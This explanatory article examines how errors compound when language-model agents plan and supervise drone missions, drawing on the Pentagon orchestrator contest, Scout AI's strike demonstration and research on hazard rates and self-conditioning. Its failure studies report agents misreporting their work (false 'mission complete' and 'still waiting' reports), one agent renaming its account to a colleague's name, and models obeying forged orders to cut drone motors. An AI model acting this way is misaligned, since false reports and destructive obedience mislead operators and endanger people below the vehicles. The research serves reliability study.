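# Error compounding in language-model agents that plan and control uncrewed systems

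## Language models as planners and commanders of uncrewed vehicles

Error compounding is the process by which small mistakes in single decisions carry forward through a long chain of decisions, making the whole chain much less reliable than any single decision in it. For example, a compass that is one degree off takes a ship further from its course with every mile. The same problem now affects large language models, programs that learn from very large bodies of text to predict how a text continues, because developers have begun to run them as agents. An agent works in a loop, in which the model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. Companies and armed forces are building agents into the software that directs uncrewed systems (drones, ground vehicles and boats with nobody aboard), where a wrong choice can send a vehicle to the wrong place.

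The military is interested in using language models to direct uncrewed vehicles because it is short of people. Ukrainian units operate their drones one at a time, and Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026) describes American commanders who cannot spare the troops to do the same. The Pentagon wants one person to direct a mixed fleet in ordinary English. Software called an orchestrator turns that person's order into tasks for several vehicles and tracks their progress. Builders of orchestrators disagree about how much of that work a language model should do.

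### From an order to a moving vehicle

In an invented mission, an operator tells an orchestrator to search a marked area with three drones and keep them out of a hospital inside it. The drones fly at 12 metres per second. The model drafts a plan, the operator approves it, and the model then makes 60 more decisions before the drones land, about 20 per drone.

The orchestrator begins by assembling the model's context, which is the text the model can read when it decides: the order, a description of the three drones, a list of the commands they accept and whatever reports have come in. Beyond its general training the model knows nothing about the mission except what stands in that text. It replies with more text, and part of the reply is a tool call, a structured request by which the model asks other software to do something. A call that sends the second drone to the start of its search lane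 might look like this:

`{"vehicle": "drone_2", "command": "go_to", "east_m": 840, "north_m": 310, "altitude_m": 60, "speed_mps": 12}`

Conventional software checks that the call has the right form and passes it to the drone's autopilot, the control software that keeps a vehicle stable and carries out movement commands. The autopilot reads its sensors and adjusts the motors many times a second, so it can bring the drone back after a gust without involving the model. But it does not correct a wrong destination. If the model had written 480 instead of 840, the call would still have the right form, and the drone would fly steadily to the wrong place. Some autopilots also enforce a geofence, a boundary that the software prevents a vehicle from crossing. Someone has to set that boundary around the hospital first, because an instruction in the operator's order does not create one.

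The drone then reports its position, its battery charge and perhaps what its camera has detected. The orchestrator adds the report to the context, which the model reads before issuing its next command. A step is one pass of this loop, in which the model reads its context and issues a command, a query or a message. A trajectory is the whole sequence of steps, results and vehicle states in one run.

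The loop lets the model react to what happens, which is the reason for using an agent, but it also lets an error at one step affect later steps. Suppose the second drone has searched only half its lane and the model writes that the lane is finished. That sentence stays in the context. At the next step, the model reads it alongside the operator's order and the drone's telemetry, with nothing to mark it as the model's mistake, and may send the drone elsewhere because of it.

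### Translating, planning and supervising

A language model can do three different jobs in this chain, and they expose the mission to its mistakes to very different degrees.

The smallest job for a language model is to translate a single order into machine commands. One of the Pentagon's examples is "Move all USV pods 5 kilometers east", where a USV is an uncrewed boat. The model can misinterpret the order, for instance by picking the wrong boats, but a person can check the commands before anything moves, and the model never has to build on its own earlier output.

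A model that plans a mission for approval gives the operator much more to check. In the hospital example, the plan would specify which drone searches which lane, in what order, at what height and by what route around the hospital. An operator in a hurry could easily miss one bad waypoint among dozens. Once the operator has approved the plan, though, conventional software can carry it out without calling the model again.

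The model's third job is to supervise the vehicles and reassign them during the mission. For example, one drone's battery may drain faster than expected, or another's camera may pick up something that might be the search target. The model decides where to send each drone, reads the outcome, and decides again. All 60 of the later decisions in the example are of this kind, and the operator, who read the plan, has read none of them.

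The number of decisions the model makes is partly a design choice. A programmer could write a fixed rule that sends any drone home when its battery falls to a quarter charge, and each such rule leaves the model fewer decisions. Designers use a language model to handle events that no rule covers, and those events are also untested.

In practice, an order can move a model from the first job, translation, to the third, supervision. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's guidance to companies includes a sample order to hold position and save battery "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". Translating this order takes one decision, but something must then watch the line and judge whether whatever crosses it is a threat. If the model translates the order into a rule that conventional software can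 apply, such as "any radar track that passes these coordinates", its work is finished. If the model has to judge what counts as a threat, the same order makes it a supervisor.

### Scout AI's Fury

The most detailed public account of a model supervising uncrewed vehicles comes from its vendor, the Californian start-up Scout AI (2026). The company describes a demonstration in which its orchestrator, Fury, directed one ground vehicle and several drones on real terrain without a script or manual steering. By its account, the commander stated an objective, and Fury submitted a plan for approval before executing anything. Fury then gave each vehicle its task in natural language, monitored the telemetry and video, and adjusted the plan as the situation changed. When one drone identified the target vehicle, Fury redirected the others. The mission ended with a battle damage assessment, a report on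 what the strike had achieved.

Scout AI says that Fury reads each vehicle's documentation and writes commands in JSON, the text format of the tool call shown above, while leaving the vehicle's flight controller unchanged. The invented mission divides the work in the same way. New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* repeats the point about flight controllers but credits Scout AI as its source, so it is not independent confirmation. Flaherty's trade-press article, *Swarm control*, also follows the company's account closely. Flaherty explains that Fury uses a vision-language-action model, which takes in video and a written instruction and outputs commands for a robot.

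*AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* (Jacobs) adds details from a Wired report on what appears to be the same demonstration. A model with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) planned the mission and delegated it to models of about 10 billion parameters, which ran on the ground vehicle and the drones. The smaller models each acted as an agent, issuing their own commands to the drive and flight software. The mission began with a short typed order. As an example of what an operator would type, press coverage gives an order to destroy a blue truck half a kilometre east of an airfield and then confirm. The system therefore had to preserve the order's meaning through two handovers, from the person to the large model and from the large model to the small ones, before any conventional software received a command.

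Accounts differ in how much they emphasize the human's role. Scout AI stresses that the commander approved the plan and that an operator stayed "in the loop for supervision". Jacobs writes that the ground vehicle reached its waypoint and launched its drones within minutes, and that the system then carried out the strike, with a live explosive charge, without real-time human intervention. By April 2026 Scout AI was calling a public demonstration a "fully autonomous, end-to-end strike mission", in a funding statement excerpted by Intelligence Community News. These descriptions can all be true, because a person can approve a plan and then watch a screen while the model makes every later decision, as in the hospital search.

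The demonstration is thin evidence of reliability. Scout AI reports one successful mission, but not how many it attempted, how many wrong commands Fury issued and later corrected, or the result of any mission in which something went wrong. One success is consistent with a success rate of 95%, but also with one of 50%. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor and former Pentagon official whom Jacobs cites, thinks the United States has to pursue such systems to remain competitive. He also points to the difficulty of verifying that the models behave reliably when related civilian models sometimes fail at online shopping. Scout AI said deployment was at least a year away.

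Evidence about ordinary language models has some bearing on Fury because Scout AI is building on existing language models, according to an account of a visit to its training ground excerpted by OODA Loop. The account describes logistics as the first use, with weapons to follow. Retraining for military tasks may remove some of the weaknesses that researchers find in the general models, but Scout AI has published nothing that would show which.

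### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge

A Pentagon contest could produce better evidence. On 13 January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, launched a prize challenge with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Its announcement, *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), offers up to $100 million for software that translates a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into "machine execution". The contest runs in sprints of increasing difficulty, and a company that fails one cannot enter the next. According to NextGenDefense, entrants supply only software, which must respect constraints the operator sets and keep working without satellite navigation, communications links or the cloud.

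Some of these requirements conflict. Lt. Gen. Frank Donovan, then director of the warfare group, said in the announcement that the human must always understand what the system is doing and why. Under the guidance that Breaking Defense quotes, companies should also show operators accurately what communications they have, "preventing false assumptions of control". Yet the software must also function when enemy jamming or terrain cuts the link, and Breaking Defense takes this to mean that the software should adapt its plan to new information without stopping to ask for instructions. An operator with no link can neither approve a change nor call the vehicles back. The number of steps the agent takes without review would then depend on how long the link is down, regardless of the number the designers intended.

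The language model's planned role varied from bid to bid. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) cites two people familiar with the contest, who said that OpenAI's technology would only turn spoken commands into digital instructions and would not be used to operate the swarm, integrate weapons or select targets. The Los Angeles Times version of Bloomberg's story, *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon’s drone swarm competition*, adds that in one winning bid another firm, Noda AI, would provide the orchestration software. It also describes a diagram from that bid that places OpenAI's software between the operator and the machines, in a section headed "Orchestrator". This is consistent with the two sources' account, because software that only translated commands would sit in the same place, but the diagram does not show where translation would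 end.

Several defence officials told Bloomberg it would be important to limit generative AI to translation and not let it control how the drones behave. They were worried about software that turns speech into operational decisions with no human in between. The contest goes well beyond simple movement commands. The Pentagon's description of the later phases includes "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination".

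Other bidders proposed a larger role for their models. Anthropic's entry, which the Pentagon did not select, would have used its model Claude both to translate a commander's intent and to coordinate the fleet, according to one unnamed person in NDTV's *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*. That person said the bid excluded targeting and weapons decisions, and that a human could monitor and stop the system. SpaceX and xAI, whose joint bid succeeded, were reportedly working across the entire project, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. Google was also selected but withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Nearly all of this comes from unnamed people and bid documents,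 and it covers what the companies proposed rather than how their models behaved in the sprints.

Almost no public information is available on this. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) carries a 19 November 2026 statement in which the department said it had advanced the program and would publish the results when the challenge is complete. The original schedule had allowed about six months. In August, NODA AI (2026) announced a $100 million Pentagon contract for its orchestration technology but did not say whether the award came out of the challenge. The company says that missions under its software continue in line with the commander's intent as communications degrade, but it gives no test data.

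Evaluators reportedly tested the entries live and assessed whether each one reduced the operator's workload and could integrate different kinds of vehicle. An orchestrator could do well on both measures and still send a drone over the hospital at its fortieth decision. The department has not said how often any entry misread an order, lost track of a vehicle or broke a constraint the operator had set.

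## How small errors add up over a long chain of actions

Suppose the model in the hospital search gets 99% of its decisions right. The search takes 60 decisions, so the chance that the model gets them all right is only 55%. An operator who checked its commands one at a time would find one mistake in a hundred, and might well trust it.

### A constant chance of error at each step

The per-step error rate is the probability that a single step is wrong in a way that matters to the mission, such as a route over the hospital. A slightly wasteful route does not count as an error. If the error rate is 1%, each step succeeds with probability p = 0.99. Two steps both succeed with probability 0.99 × 0.99, about 98%, and n steps all succeed with probability pⁿ. For 60 steps, this is 55%. With an error rate of 0.1%, it would be 94%.

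The same equation shows how many steps an agent can complete half the time. Setting pⁿ equal to 0.5 and solving for n gives n = ln(0.5)/ln(p), which is 69 steps for the 99% model. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) gives the general form, ln(s)/ln(p), for any success rate s. An operator who needed the 99% model to succeed 80% of the time could give it only 22 steps.

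| Chance that one step is right | Chance that all 60 are right | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2% | 7 |
| 95% | 5% | 14 |
| 99% | 55% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 94% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.4% | 6,931 |

Some people conclude from this arithmetic that long chains must fail, because p stays below 1 however good the model is, and pⁿ therefore shrinks towards zero as n grows. The machine-learning researcher Yann LeCun made a well-known version of this argument in a 2023 talk, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes text one piece at a time and feeds each piece back in before writing the next, so a long answer is a long chain.

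The mathematics is correct, but it assumes that errors occur independently, that their rate stays constant throughout the run, and that nothing corrects them. If any of these assumptions is false, the real success rate could be much higher or lower than pⁿ.

### Small gains near perfect accuracy

Sinha and colleagues use the same formula to argue for optimism. When the per-step accuracy p is close to 1, the number of steps a model can complete half the time is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles that number. Raising accuracy from 90% to 90.5% adds less than half a step, while raising it from 99% to 99.5% adds 69 steps. Someone who tests only single decisions sees a gain of half a percentage point in both cases and may think that progress has nearly stopped, which is the illusion in the paper's title.

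Small differences in accuracy per step can greatly change how long a task a model can complete. In one experiment, researchers gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99, then a list of words whose numbers it had to look up and add. The longest list that the model could add correctly at least 80% of the time was 120 words for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 2,176 for GPT-5. If errors came at a constant rate, these lengths would correspond to accuracies of about 99.8%, 99.95% and 99.99% per word. A test of single additions would hardly separate the three models, even though GPT-5's list was 18 times as long as Gemini's.

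All three are 2025 models that can reason in text before they answer, which made a large difference. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two very large models that had to answer directly, could not get past six words, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of V3, got past 100.

Failure at 60 steps, or at 600, is therefore not inevitable. But adding numbers is an unusually well-defined task. Each step has one right answer, the model is given the whole plan in advance, and all the steps are equally hard. A model that adds with 99.99% accuracy may be far less accurate at judging whether a blurred shape on a camera feed is the search target. Sinha and colleagues describe improvement on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. The optimistic reading also depends on the same premises as the pessimistic one, since a tenfold cut in the error rate gives ten times the length only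 if the rate measured on short tasks persists in long ones.

### Errors that arrive together

When some missions are harder for the model than others, errors bunch together in the harder ones, and calculating pⁿ from the average error rate underestimates how many missions succeed. For example, if the model makes no errors in nine missions out of ten, but misunderstands the order in the tenth and gets 10% of its steps wrong, the error rate still averages 1% per step. The nine missions succeed and the tenth almost certainly fails, so the overall success rate is 90%, compared with 55% if errors were independent.

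Agents seem to complete some tasks nearly always and fail others nearly always. The research organisation METR times people on software and research tasks and runs agents on the same tasks, often several times each. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that an agent's repeated runs of a task all ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. This finding concerns whole runs rather than steps, but it is evidence against using one value of p for every mission.

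Errors also cluster within a run instead of occurring independently. Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson published in 2025, puts an agent in charge of a simulated vending business. The individual decisions are simple, but a run can exceed 20 million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that every model Backlund and Petersson evaluated had some runs that derailed after the agent misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck in a loop. An agent in a loop repeats its mistake at every step until something interrupts it.

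Wang and colleagues describe an example from a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code through the company chat, then copy the code and start a server. Logged in as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. Independent errors at a rate of 1% per step would essentially never produce 81 wrong turns in a row, but these turns all followed from one false assumption, that Alex had received the question.

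Roboticists studied a similar problem long before language-model agents existed. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) covers imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert's demonstrations. An expert driver keeps the car on the road, so the demonstrations contain few examples of how to return from the verge. A program that copies the driver almost perfectly on the road may still drift off it once. It is then in a situation its training did not cover, where it is much more likely to make another mistake.

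Ross and colleagues express this as a bound, which two of them had proved in earlier work. Let ε be the program's error rate in the situations that the expert met, let T be the number of steps, and let each step carry a penalty between 0 and 1. The program's expected total penalty then exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. The square arises because a first mistake can come at any of T steps, with a probability of about ε each time, and in the worst case it spoils all of the up to T remaining steps. They add that the bound is tight, meaning that in some problems the extra penalty does grow with the square of the number of steps.

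In the hospital search, isolated mistakes at a rate of 1% would average 0.6 per mission. If the first mistake instead spoiled every step after it, the average would be about 15. The chance of a mission with no mistakes is 55% in both cases. The simple model therefore gives the chance of a mission with no mistakes but not how much goes wrong in the others, which may matter more to people below the drones.

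It is less clear how far the bound applies to language models. They first learn by a kind of imitation, predicting text that people wrote, and during that training they never continue from their own mistakes. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good attempts of its own, so the model encounters some of the situations that its errors create. The bound describes a worst case, and Ross and colleagues had no language-model agents to test it on.

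### Whether the error rate holds steady

The best-known argument for a constant error rate is Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), which reanalysed METR's results on 170 tasks. Ord measured the length of a task by the time a person needs for it, and examined how an agent's hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next minute given that it has not failed yet, changes as the task goes on. A constant hazard rate fitted the data about as well as the more complicated curve METR had used.

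A constant hazard rate is the pⁿ model with minutes in place of steps. Each agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. The model also predicts that the task length an agent completes 80% of the time is about a third of its half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the measured ratio was a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

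Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard rate would predict. Their success rate was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard rate would imply about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%. Ord thought people might be better at correcting their errors, but he also pointed out that combining results from people with different abilities could produce the same pattern.

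In February 2026, Ord changed his mind and concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably become less likely to fail as a task proceeds. He based this on a reanalysis of METR's data that fitted a Weibull distribution, in which the probability of getting through a task of length t is exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ). Here λ sets the overall scale, and k determines whether the hazard rate stays constant during the task (k = 1), falls (k < 1) or rises (k > 1). The estimates of k were below 1 for every agent, mostly around 0.6, and 0.37 for people.

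If the hazard falls as a task goes on, an agent is less reliable on short tasks than it would be under a constant hazard with the same half-life. Under a constant hazard, an agent completes 99% of tasks that are about one seventieth as long as its half-life. Under a Weibull model with a shape parameter k of 0.6, tasks must be less than one thousandth as long as the half-life to reach the same success rate. The data cannot settle which model is right, because METR's own curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a task length for 99% reliability that is 20 times as long as the Weibull's. Ord calls the task lengths for 99% reliability "deeply uncertain".

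Zhao disputes the conclusion that the hazard declines. Suppose that half of all tasks have an error rate of 1% per step and the other half 10%, and that neither rate ever changes. The average success rate is 63% at 10 steps and 47% at 20. A single constant rate that gave 63% at 10 steps would give only 39% at 20. Errors seem to become rarer in the averages because the long tasks that agents complete are mostly the easy ones. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao proves more generally that a curve of success against task length can look as if the hazard declines even when it is constant or rising within every task.

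Repeated runs of the same task can help get around this problem because the agreement between them indicates how much tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose agents complete half of all tasks of a certain length. If the tasks are equally hard, two runs of the same task will both succeed a quarter of the time. If agents always complete half of the tasks and never the others, both runs will succeed half the time. Zhao uses this agreement to estimate how the hazard changes within a task.

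In METR's public data, Zhao found no agent whose hazard clearly declined. For the five most capable models in the older of two data releases, the estimates pointed to a rising hazard. In the newer release, the main analysis gave the same result for nine of the ten top models, but for none of them when Zhao used only tasks whose length was measured by timing people. The method also depends on assumptions that cannot be verified from the data, such as that tasks of different lengths vary in difficulty in the same way. A rising hazard might only mean that a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs to do it. Zhao thinks settling the question will take experiments that run the same task at several lengths.

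### Models that repeat their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues had already run a controlled experiment of roughly this kind, with the same word-and-number dictionary. The model received one word per turn, rather than a whole list at once, and had to reply with the running total. They tested the open models Qwen3, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and Gemma3, with 4 to 27 billion, and told them to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, the largest Qwen3, had less than a 50% chance of having given every total correctly. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50%.

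When language models had to keep a running total over many turns, their error rate rose as the run went on. This was not just the effect of earlier mistakes carrying forward, because the test also scored each turn separately and counted an update as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong. The models stayed nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers, or only add pairs of them. Most of the difficulty came from having to keep a total up to date at the same time. An agent that tracks three drones has to do something similar with their positions and searched lanes.

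Accuracy may fall over a long task because the context grows with every turn, and models often perform worse with long contexts. It may also fall because the context fills with the model's own errors. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen fraction of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the fraction of wrong answers increased. A model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its context contains its own earlier ones, an effect they call self-conditioning.

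This probably happens because language models learn to continue the patterns in a text, and a list of wrong totals is naturally followed by another wrong total. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but even these models got worse as the proportion of errors in it rose.

When Sinha and colleagues switched on Qwen3's reasoning mode, its accuracy at turn 100 was the same however many of its earlier answers were wrong, even when all were. They suggest that reinforcement learning had made the model less likely to continue the pattern of its earlier answers. Another possible reason is that the experiment deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model started fresh each turn. Asking Gemma3 to think step by step did not eliminate the effect of earlier errors.

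This is good news for anyone building an orchestrator on a current reasoning model, but it may not fully carry over to supervising drones. The reasoning models did not refer back to their earlier answers, and they didn't need to in this task because the words and the dictionary remained in the context. A model that supervises drones often has to rely on what it wrote earlier and cannot ignore it. If it recorded twenty minutes ago that the second drone had finished its lane, that note may be the only evidence it has.

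There is some evidence of self-conditioning outside arithmetic. Sinha and colleagues examined annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that something like it occurred in about 20% of those from GAIA, 48% from ALFWorld and 33% from WebShop. The percentages are rough because the history in these runs was not controlled and, as they acknowledge, judging which steps are correct is subjective in such tasks.

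As tasks get longer, the kind of error may change as well as the rate. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built tasks that required progressively more steps and collected over 3,100 trajectories from GPT-5 and Claude agents working on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Failures of planning and memory, such as forgetting a constraint, made up a larger share of failures in the longer tasks. A language model classified the causes of failure, and it agreed well with human experts on a sample of 40 trajectories. The paper also describes robot agents that can reliably move one coloured cube but fail completely when a task needs three moves in a row. If each move succeeded 90% of the time independently, the agent would still complete all three 73% of the time. If long missions bring failures that hardly occur in short ones, a developer cannot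 measure p on short tasks and apply it to long ones.

### Errors that nobody corrects

Many mistakes need not ruin the hospital search. A drone that starts at the wrong end of its lane can fly back, though this uses some battery. If the agent notices and repairs nine in ten errors before they do harm, the rate of harmful errors falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of success rises from 55% to 94%. A reliable check between steps could have the same effect.

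Recovery also changes the bound in imitation learning. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows in proportion to the task length T instead of T². If one wrong action can ruin everything that follows, as a crash does, u can be as large as T and the bound grows with T² again.

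This better result holds only if ε is the error rate in the situations that the program itself gets into. Ross and colleagues designed a training method, DAgger, to meet this condition. The program acts, an expert labels the right action for each situation it reached, and the program trains on these examples along with the old ones before acting again. DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering in a kart-racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. The equivalent for an orchestrator would be to train and test the model on missions that have already gone slightly wrong.

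The most detailed evidence on whether current agents repair their errors unprompted is discouraging. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues traced the origin of the error in 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. The typical error entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error.

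The study shows that agents often fail to correct an error even when the context contains evidence against it. Its figures cannot be used to estimate how often agents repair their errors, because the sample contains only failures. A run in which an agent noticed its mistake and fixed it would probably have succeeded, and so would not be in the sample. A language model did the annotation, although each judgement had to cite a particular step that readers can check.

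### Uses of the simple model

None of the three premises holds in general, but pⁿ is still useful for rough design decisions. When errors are rare, it is close to e⁻ᴱ, where E is the expected number of errors (the number of steps multiplied by the error rate). The chance of a run without errors is about 37% when E is 1 and about 90% when E is 0.1. Halving the number of decisions the model makes therefore helps about as much as halving its error rate. If fixed rules for battery levels and lane changes handled 30 of the 60 decisions, the 99% model's chance of a mission without errors would rise from 55% to 74%, provided the rules worked.

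The formula also gives testers a baseline for their results, a use that Ord suggested for his constant hazard rate. Suppose a developer measures 99% accuracy on isolated decisions and then runs many complete 60-step missions. A success rate near 55% would be consistent with the formula. If 85% succeeded, the agent would be repairing errors or the errors would be concentrated in a few missions. The developer could find out which by checking whether the failures had something in common, such as an ambiguous order. If only 30% succeeded, the agent would be making more errors in long missions than in the isolated tests, possibly because of its own earlier mistakes.

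The formula pⁿ, where p is a model's success rate on single decisions and n is the number of decisions, is a poor way to forecast how often a particular mission will succeed. Clustered errors and the agent's repairs push the true rate above pⁿ, while unfamiliar situations and the tendency of earlier errors to cause new ones push it below. Nobody has measured the size of these effects for an agent that directs vehicles. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists as an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability over such tasks. A developer who has tested only single decisions has to run complete missions many times to learn how often they succeed.

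## What goes wrong when language models fly drones in tests

*A Universal Large Language Model* (Ramos-Silva and Burke, 2026) reports more than a thousand tests of language models on complete drone missions, nearly all in simulation. The models used DroneServer, a program that gives a model 98 tools for commanding a drone and passes its tool calls to either of the two main open-source autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4. Most of the models completed nearly all of the simple missions. In another benchmark, MissionBench, the best of 22 models completed only about a third of its missions. The gap probably comes mostly from perception, because MissionBench makes the model navigate by camera, while DroneServer gives it distances and position readings.

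### Short missions with DroneServer

At the start of a DroneServer trial, the model receives one order in plain English, such as to fly a square with 60-metre sides at a height of 20 metres, checking that the drone has reached each corner before moving on. The model then issues every command the drone receives. A separate program records the flight, and Ramos-Silva and Burke scored each trial from the altitudes and positions in that record, not from the model's account of what it had done.

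Six of the missions are ordinary jobs:

- take off, hover and land
- fly to a point 60 metres north
- fly the square
- write a plan of three waypoints, hand it to the autopilot and watch it through to the end
- fly 60 metres out and come back using the autopilot's return function
- change one autopilot setting, then restore it

Two more missions give the model a dangerous order and check whether the drone stays safe. The tests covered ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Grok 4.20 ran both with and without reasoning, making eleven configurations. Each configuration flew all eight missions five times on each simulated autopilot, and 863 of the 880 flights produced a usable score.

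The eleven configurations passed between 75.9% and 100% of their ordinary missions on ArduPilot, and between 60% and 100% on PX4. Eight reached 90% on ArduPilot, and seven did on PX4. A conventional script without a language model passed all eight missions it could run, so jobs this simple don't need a language model. The trials are useful because they show how models handle a real autopilot's commands and replies, which they would also have to do when carrying out orders for which no script exists.

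On ArduPilot, the models made about 34 tool calls per flight, many of them requests for telemetry. If errors came at a constant rate, a model that passed 90% of these flights would make a mission-ending mistake in about 0.3% of its calls. But the failures were clustered by configuration. On PX4, three configurations succeeded with the three-waypoint plan in all five attempts, and three others failed in all five. An operator who knows only that a model passes 90% of its missions cannot tell whether its failures are spread randomly across missions or whether it fails every mission of a particular kind.

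Small models did much worse when a mission had several steps. Ramos-Silva and Burke also ran models with up to 8 billion parameters on a laptop, once per mission. The two that completed the set could take off, hover and land, and passed the test with an out-of-bounds destination, but they failed all six missions that needed several steps. This may matter for systems like Scout AI's Fury, whose vehicles reportedly carried models of about 10 billion parameters, although Scout AI may have trained its models for the job. Larger models also had trouble with longer missions, and succeeded in only three of nine trials when they had to supervise a survey lasting more than ten minutes.

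With only five trials per mission, a model that passes all five could have a true success rate anywhere from 57% to 100%, by the 95% confidence interval that Ramos-Silva and Burke use. Even 30 passes in 30 ordinary missions are consistent with a true rate of 89%. Ramos-Silva and Burke therefore decline to treat their results as a ranking of the models.

Ramos-Silva and Burke also changed four of the rules after flights had begun, each time making it easier to pass. For example, they first required the drone to come within 15 metres of its destination, then relaxed this to 20. They had a fair reason, because one of DroneServer's own tools gave the models 20 metres as the arrival distance. By their count, the four changes account for only four passes, so the pass rates are slightly generous. The scoring was also lenient on the hover mission, in which the model is supposed to hold the drone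 still for about ten seconds. All 110 flights passed because nothing checked how long the drone held still. They wrote the software, designed the tests and scored them, and nobody outside the team reviewed the work, though they have released the flight records.

### Faults in the models and faults in the software

To study the failures, Ramos-Silva and Burke combined these flights with trials of other models, longer missions and 27 flights of real drones inside a netted cage, 25 of which succeeded. That gave 1,037 scored trials, of which 123 failed. They sorted the failures into 17 classes, and the three largest classes account for 49 failures.

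In the largest class, with 20 trials, the model issued its next command before the drone had arrived. The order was to fly 60 metres north and then use the return function. DroneServer's movement tool replies with "success" as soon as the autopilot accepts a command, which can be long before the drone reaches its destination. The models took this reply as confirmation of arrival and sent the return command too early. The tool's description explains the difference and includes an instruction to check for arrival, which the models ignored. But Ramos-Silva and Burke accept a large part of the blame, because a reply of "success" is easy to misread.

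The 16 failures in the next class began with a defect in DroneServer. The software accepted a plan of several waypoints and reported that the mission had started, but never flew it properly. In 10 of these trials, the model repeated DroneServer's false report that the mission was complete. After Ramos-Silva and Burke fixed the defect and flew the affected missions again, some models still failed on PX4 because of a weakness in the models that the defect had hidden. Their drones armed and climbed but never left the launch point. Another 13 failures came from models that followed a forged order to do something destructive, such as cutting the motors.

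DroneServer had other faults. In one mission, the model must look up the nearest hospital with Google Maps, fly there and return. Three defects in DroneServer caused most failures in the first scored round, and in the final results 37 of 51 trials succeeded. Another tool could report an invented battery charge of 10% when a battery had not been calibrated, which may have led some models to refuse to fly.

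Faults in conventional software caused some of the 123 failures, and language models caused the others. Both count towards the risk to an operator, because any real orchestrator will surround its model with a great deal of conventional software. The distinction matters mainly for repair. Programmers can fix a defect like the invented battery charge and write a test that stops it returning, but they can't do the same for a model's tendency to interpret "success" as "arrived", although a clearer reply from the tool might prevent most of the resulting damage.

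### Finding the way by camera

MissionBench tests models that take in images as well as text. In *Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents*, Navaratnarajah, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 120 missions in five simulated environments. They used 30 of them for the main comparison and ran each one three times per model. The orders are short and leave much to the model. Examples include reading a car's number plate, dropping a package next to a tent and following the main road. At each step, the model receives the latest picture from the drone's camera, up to two earlier pictures and a list of its past actions. It then chooses a direction and a distance, or declares the mission finished.

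Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the models, completing 34.8% of the missions. Gemini Robotics 1.6 completed 32.2%, Claude Opus 4.6 3.3% and GPT-5.4 2.0%. People who flew the same missions succeeded 84.4% of the time.

Some runs failed because the model stopped too early. Gemini 3.1 Pro used 46% of its allowed steps on average. If it had used all of them in every failed run, the average would have been at least 65%, so it must have declared some missions finished before it had succeeded or run out of steps. Claude Opus 4.6 mostly had the opposite problem. It used 83% of its steps on average, but its average progress towards the target was only 19%, which suggests a lot of aimless movement.

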